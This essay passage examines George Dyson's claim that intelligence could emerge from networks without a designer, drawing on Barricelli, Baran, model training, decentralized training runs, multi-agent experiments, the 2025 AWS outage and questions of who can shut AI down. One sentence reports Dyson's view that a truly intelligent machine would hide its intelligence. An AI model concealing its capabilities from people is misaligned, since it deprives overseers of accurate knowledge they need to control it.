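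Farmer decided on reflection that ownership mattered more than design. No company profits when a cell copies its DNA, but Microsoft profited from every copy of Windows and had an interest in steering what came next. Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, answered that customers could keep, replace or ignore the software they bought. Even if he was right about customers, Farmer's point weakens the idea that the market selects code as blindly as nature selects genes.

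Baran wanted a network that delivered messages after an attack, and engineers have kept packet switching because it delivers data well. That kind of selection should improve delivery, but it gives no advantage to a network that thinks. This doesn't refute Dyson, because evolution sometimes produces abilities it never selected for. For example, some brains can do algebra, although brains evolved to keep animals alive. But Dyson still needs some further reason to expect thought from the network.

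Barricelli ran into this problem. His patterns had become better only at surviving among other patterns. "No matter how many mutations occur," he wrote, the numbers would never become more than "plain numbers". In 1959 he therefore gave them a task, using a computer to read each pattern as a strategy for Tac-Tix, a simple game on a six-by-six board. When two patterns competed for the same place, they played each other, and the winner reproduced.

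Barricelli estimated that the patterns would need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of computer time, to play slightly better than a human who had just learned the game. In 1963 they briefly reached that level on the much larger Atlas computer in Manchester, then improved no further. Barricelli blamed tight limits on computer time and program length. He may have been right, since the machines were tiny by later standards. Still, this was the only experiment in the series that selected for anything like intelligence, and an experimenter had to choose the game and reward the winners.

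Dyson could answer that the thinking would happen in the software, which the network merely carries. People pay for programs that solve their problems, so the market may well favour intelligent ones. This is probably his strongest reply, but it changes the argument. Companies that see a demand for intelligent software will try to build it on purpose, so the resulting intelligence would have designers.

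Baran partly borrowed his network's tolerance of damage from McCulloch's account of brain surgery, but copying one feature of a brain gives no reason to expect the others, so this resemblance doesn't support the step from network to mind. Dyson seems not to have relied heavily on it. In 1998 he called the comparison between computers and brains "the metaphor of fifty years ago" and hoped for a better one from molecular biology, where strings of code act directly on one another.

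### People as parts of the mind

Leonard's question about routers is easier to answer if the collective includes people, as Dyson always intended. He told Leonard that the Internet "wouldn't function for a minute" without the people at their desks. In *CODE* he described the user at a terminal as a possible "synapse", a junction through which one running program affects another. Someone who reads a message, makes a decision and types a reply carries a signal from one machine to the next and changes it on the way.

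This gives the network plenty of intelligence, but it makes the conclusion less surprising. Human societies solved problems collectively long before computers, and Dyson's history of the idea starts with Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial person made up of its citizens. Dyson acknowledges this continuity when he writes that cooperation between people and microprocessors is "unprecedented, not in kind, but in suddenness and scale". But if people supply most of the thinking, the network has only made an old form of intelligence faster and larger. To show that a further mind had formed, Dyson would need to identify something the whole can do that neither its people nor its programs can do separately.

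Dyson didn't expect being part of such a mind to be entirely pleasant. He told Leonard that for single-celled organisms, the arrival of many-celled ones was "the end of freedom", and he thought people had reached a similar stage. He worried more about people becoming less intelligent than about machines becoming too clever. Babies have more neurons than adults because the growing brain discards those it doesn't use, and people might lose unused skills in the same way. He repaired traditional kayaks partly to keep one such skill alive.

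People inside the collective might also fail to recognise it. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dyson warns that an artificial intelligence may operate on a level or a timescale that humans cannot follow. Manvar and Zafuta (2011), in *Global Intelligence*, quote a more general version from the book: a system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and one complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Dyson offers this as a paradox and doesn't prove it. Even if it is true, complexity would be necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, since the weather is also too complicated for anyone to understand fully and isn't intelligent.

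The idea helps explain why a collective mind might be hard to detect. It also makes the claim hard to test, because a lack of visible intelligence would be very weak evidence against it. And people can often control things they don't fully understand. Boehm and Baran, for example, could correct their routing rule when blocks began to bounce, because they controlled every simulated station. On a network with thousands of owners, the same repair would work only if enough of them agreed to install it.

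## Has machine intelligence arisen in the way Dyson described?

In his lecture at Wake Forest University in January 2000, Dyson described the classic idea of artificial intelligence as a machine that sits on your desk, understands your jokes and is obviously intelligent. "I have grave doubts that I will ever live to see that," he said. He expected something more like the "artificial stupidity" of the animated paper clip that offered to help people print an envelope. He thought real intelligence would be more diffuse and might not speak English or work on a human timescale.

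Dyson was wrong about the jokes. In 2026 anyone with a laptop can talk to a program that explains a pun and writes working software. The laptop does little of the computing, though, because companies train and run the leading models in large data centres. The largest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

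Dyson told the same audience that artificial intelligence would evolve by natural processes, without "some engineer programming the whole thing". He was right that no engineer would program the whole thing, but particular companies set out to build these models, paid for them and succeeded. That is very different from an intelligence forming without anyone intending it.

### Abilities that nobody wrote

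The way these models learn gives Dyson more support. A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can translate text or explain a joke, although no programmer wrote rules for doing either. Nobody builds the meanings of words into today's models either, although the journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls in an excerpt from *The God Test* that in 1983 he, like most people in AI, assumed humans would have to.

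Much of the models' training text comes from the Internet, where people put it mostly with no thought of training a machine. Dyson counted people as part of the collective, so he could fairly say that millions of them supplied the models' knowledge without a plan. This is probably the best evidence for his view since the book came out. But the models needed the Internet only as a source of text, and they would have learned just as much from the same text on a network with one central exchange instead of Baran's distributed design.

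Farmer's objection that software has designers who want something from it still applies. Companies choose the text and the training goal, then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. They can't write an ability in directly, but they can test for it and train again if it is missing. This is more like breeding than engineering or natural selection, because breeders choose which animals reproduce but don't design their bodies.

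Dyson made a similar comparison at a 2019 meeting, published as *AI That Evolves in the Wild*. He said he was interested in "wild AI" and not in "domesticated AI", which he described as "the stuff that people are trying to sell". By that standard, the leading models are domesticated. He also said that he believed in AI without needing proof, and that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is clever enough to hide its intelligence. No evidence could count against a belief like that, but it is still possible to look for things that resemble what he described.

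Models that anyone can download are somewhat closer to the wild kind. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy it to their own machines, train it further and combine it with others, much as Barricelli's patterns crossed. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, had a program search for good ways to mix the weights of three models, one trained for Japanese and two for mathematics. On mathematics problems written in Japanese, the original models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30 percent. A mixture no larger than any one of them scored 52 percent. The program found the recipe, but the researchers chose the parent models and the test, just as Barricelli had to choose a game.

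### A model trained on 330 scattered machines

Training doesn't always need a data centre. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a language model over the public Internet on machines owned by other people. They divided the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one. Small coordinating programs sent each batch of text through one machine per stage, favouring fast machines and skipping any that had failed. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background, so none had to stop and wait for the others.

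The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Baran had planned for unreliable parts in much the same way. The machines trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional cluster, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally.

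But this was a planned project. Pluralis Research, the company behind it, chose the model and the data. A single program called the Authorizer controlled which machines could join and assigned each one a stage. The run was also tiny by current standards. Even at a full kilowatt each, the contributed machines would together have used about one three-thousandth of the power available at New Carlisle.

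In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part without permission, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few people have at home. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained centrally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so matching it in 2026 still left the method years behind the leading companies. Covenant was also partly centralised, because a validator program chose which participants' updates to use and everyone exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

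The largest companies may eventually spread their training across several sites as well, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. Even a run spread out this way could have a single owner.

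### Groups of agents

Dyson's argument also requires groups of programs to do things that their members can't do alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested a simple case in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They ran groups of 24 to 200 agents, each a separate copy of a language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points otherwise. An agent could remember only its own last few rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Whole groups still came to agree on one name. Some groups favoured particular names even though agents on their own had shown no preference.

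Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might have read about this experiment, a standard one in social science, and reproduced the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that the instructions gave agents a reason only to match their current partner. It also cited groups running Llama 3.1 that agreed on one name and then spontaneously switched to another. A memorised answer would not easily explain that switch, so the agreement probably came from the interactions.

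Dividing up a problem would be a more impressive achievement for a group than agreeing on a name. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) looked for this in a guessing game in which agents couldn't talk and received only minimal feedback about the group as a whole. They complemented one another best when the experimenter gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. Some of the coordination therefore came from the instructions, and the experiment covered only one task.

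None of this amounts to a group with beliefs and aims of its own. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes to look for something closer to a mind by placing small learning programs in an artificial universe, descended from the kind Barricelli used, and seeing whether their messages give rise to a shared model of themselves. The proposal has no results yet.

Dyson expected a collective intelligence to be too complicated to understand, but groups of agents are in one way easier to study than groups of people, because an experimenter can put identical copies of an agent in the same situation thousands of times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that used measurements of single agents to predict a whole population's behaviour, even though nobody had designed that behaviour.

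Collective behaviour can also be stupid. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions programs competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites. They made so many requests that some of the sites went down, as if someone had attacked them. Nobody had planned the outages, and they served no one's purpose.

### Is the Internet still Baran's network?

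Baran's simulated grid could lose about half its stations and keep most of the survivors connected, partly because no station mattered much more than another. The Internet grew less evenly, with a few nodes having very many links and most having few. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks*, removed nodes from a map of the Internet with about 6,200 nodes and measured the average number of steps between those left. Removing 2.5 percent at random had no effect on that average, but removing the 2.5 percent with the most links more than tripled it. Random failures mostly hit nodes with few links, since these are so common, whereas an attacker can choose the most connected ones.

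Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) disputed this picture in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet*. A router, which forwards packets, can handle many slow links or a few very fast ones, but not many very fast ones. Routers with many links therefore tend to sit at the edges, where they serve many customers, while the core is a mesh of fast routers with few links each. Destroying a router with many links would mainly cut off its own customers. In addition, each node on the earlier map was an entire network, such as an Internet provider, which an enemy couldn't destroy by hitting one building.

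Doyle and colleagues seem to be right about the hardware. They thought the more serious weaknesses lay in the protocols that all the machines share. A failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to other companies, shows how much damage a fault above the level of cables and routers can do. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one of its databases in northern Virginia became unreachable, and many well-known websites and apps stopped working.

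Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintained the database's Internet address. Three copies of one program ran independently, so that losing one would do no harm. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no address. The software couldn't repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand. The database was back in about three hours, but some services that depended on it didn't recover until the next afternoon.

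Packets could still cross the Internet by many routes that night, but the computers sending them had no address to use. The network would have scored almost perfectly on Baran's measure of survivability. The Internet still moves data much as he intended, but many of the services people use depend on a few companies, a pattern closer to what he called a decentralized network. Dyson warned of this danger in January 2000, days after AOL and Time Warner announced their merger, when he said that very big forces were moving into the Internet and might "turn it into something else".

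### What "no one in control" can mean

Dyson (2019) thought people had already lost control, writing in *Childhood's End* that "no one is at the controls." One of his examples was a live traffic map, which begins to steer the traffic it reports if enough drivers follow it. He thought search engines had begun to steer human thought in the same way. Yet he also wrote that "new gatekeepers" ruled a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information, which implies that somebody still has some control.

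Dyson developed the idea in *Analogia* (2020), where he divides the history of technology into four epochs. In the fourth, he writes, "Humans were still in the loop but no longer in control" (quoted in Lapham's Quarterly's *The World in Time*, 2021). In the lines that follow, he argues that people blame "the algorithm", or whoever controls it, without realising that no identifiable algorithm is in charge any more (quoted in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*, 2021).

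Dyson attributes this loss of control to a return to analog computing, which works with continuous signals and stores its complexity in connections instead of code. At the 2019 meeting, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis replied that the choice between continuous and digital signals was only a matter of engineering, and that whether a machine stores its instructions separately or builds them into its structure was a different issue. Dyson agreed that he was making too much of the contrast between signals. Language models partly support both men. They run on digital chips, as Hillis would have expected, but their abilities lie in the weights of their connections rather than in lines of code.

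"No one in control" can mean that a system has no central router, that nobody designed its behaviour, or that nobody can stop it. Dyson tends to treat these as one condition, but a system can meet the first without the other two. Baran's network had no central router, but he and Boehm chose and corrected its routing rule, and the Air Force could have shut down every station if it had built and owned them.

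A system can also behave in ways nobody designed and still have an obvious owner. Drivers following a live map produce traffic patterns nobody planned, but the company that runs the map can change how it suggests routes or turn it off. A language model in a data centre has abilities nobody programmed, and its owner can shut it down too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres make AI easier for governments to regulate, because they are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations.

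A downloadable model may come from the same kind of data centre, but once thousands of people have copied it, nobody can recall every copy. Whether it can be stopped depends much more on who has copies than on how the network routes packets. Splitting a model among contributors can even make it easier to stop. The model in the Agora run was divided into seven stages, and no contributor held all of them. If everyone holding a particular stage had left, the remaining contributors could not have used their parts without a backup.

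More recently, Dyson has worried that people who could stop a machine will no longer want to. In *George Dyson*, an undated profile probably from 2025, the photographer Christopher Michel reports that Dyson is less concerned about an AI catastrophe than about "Good AI", which works so well that people gradually hand over their judgment and even their curiosity. The wording is Michel's, but the concern fits what Dyson said in 2000 about people becoming less intelligent.
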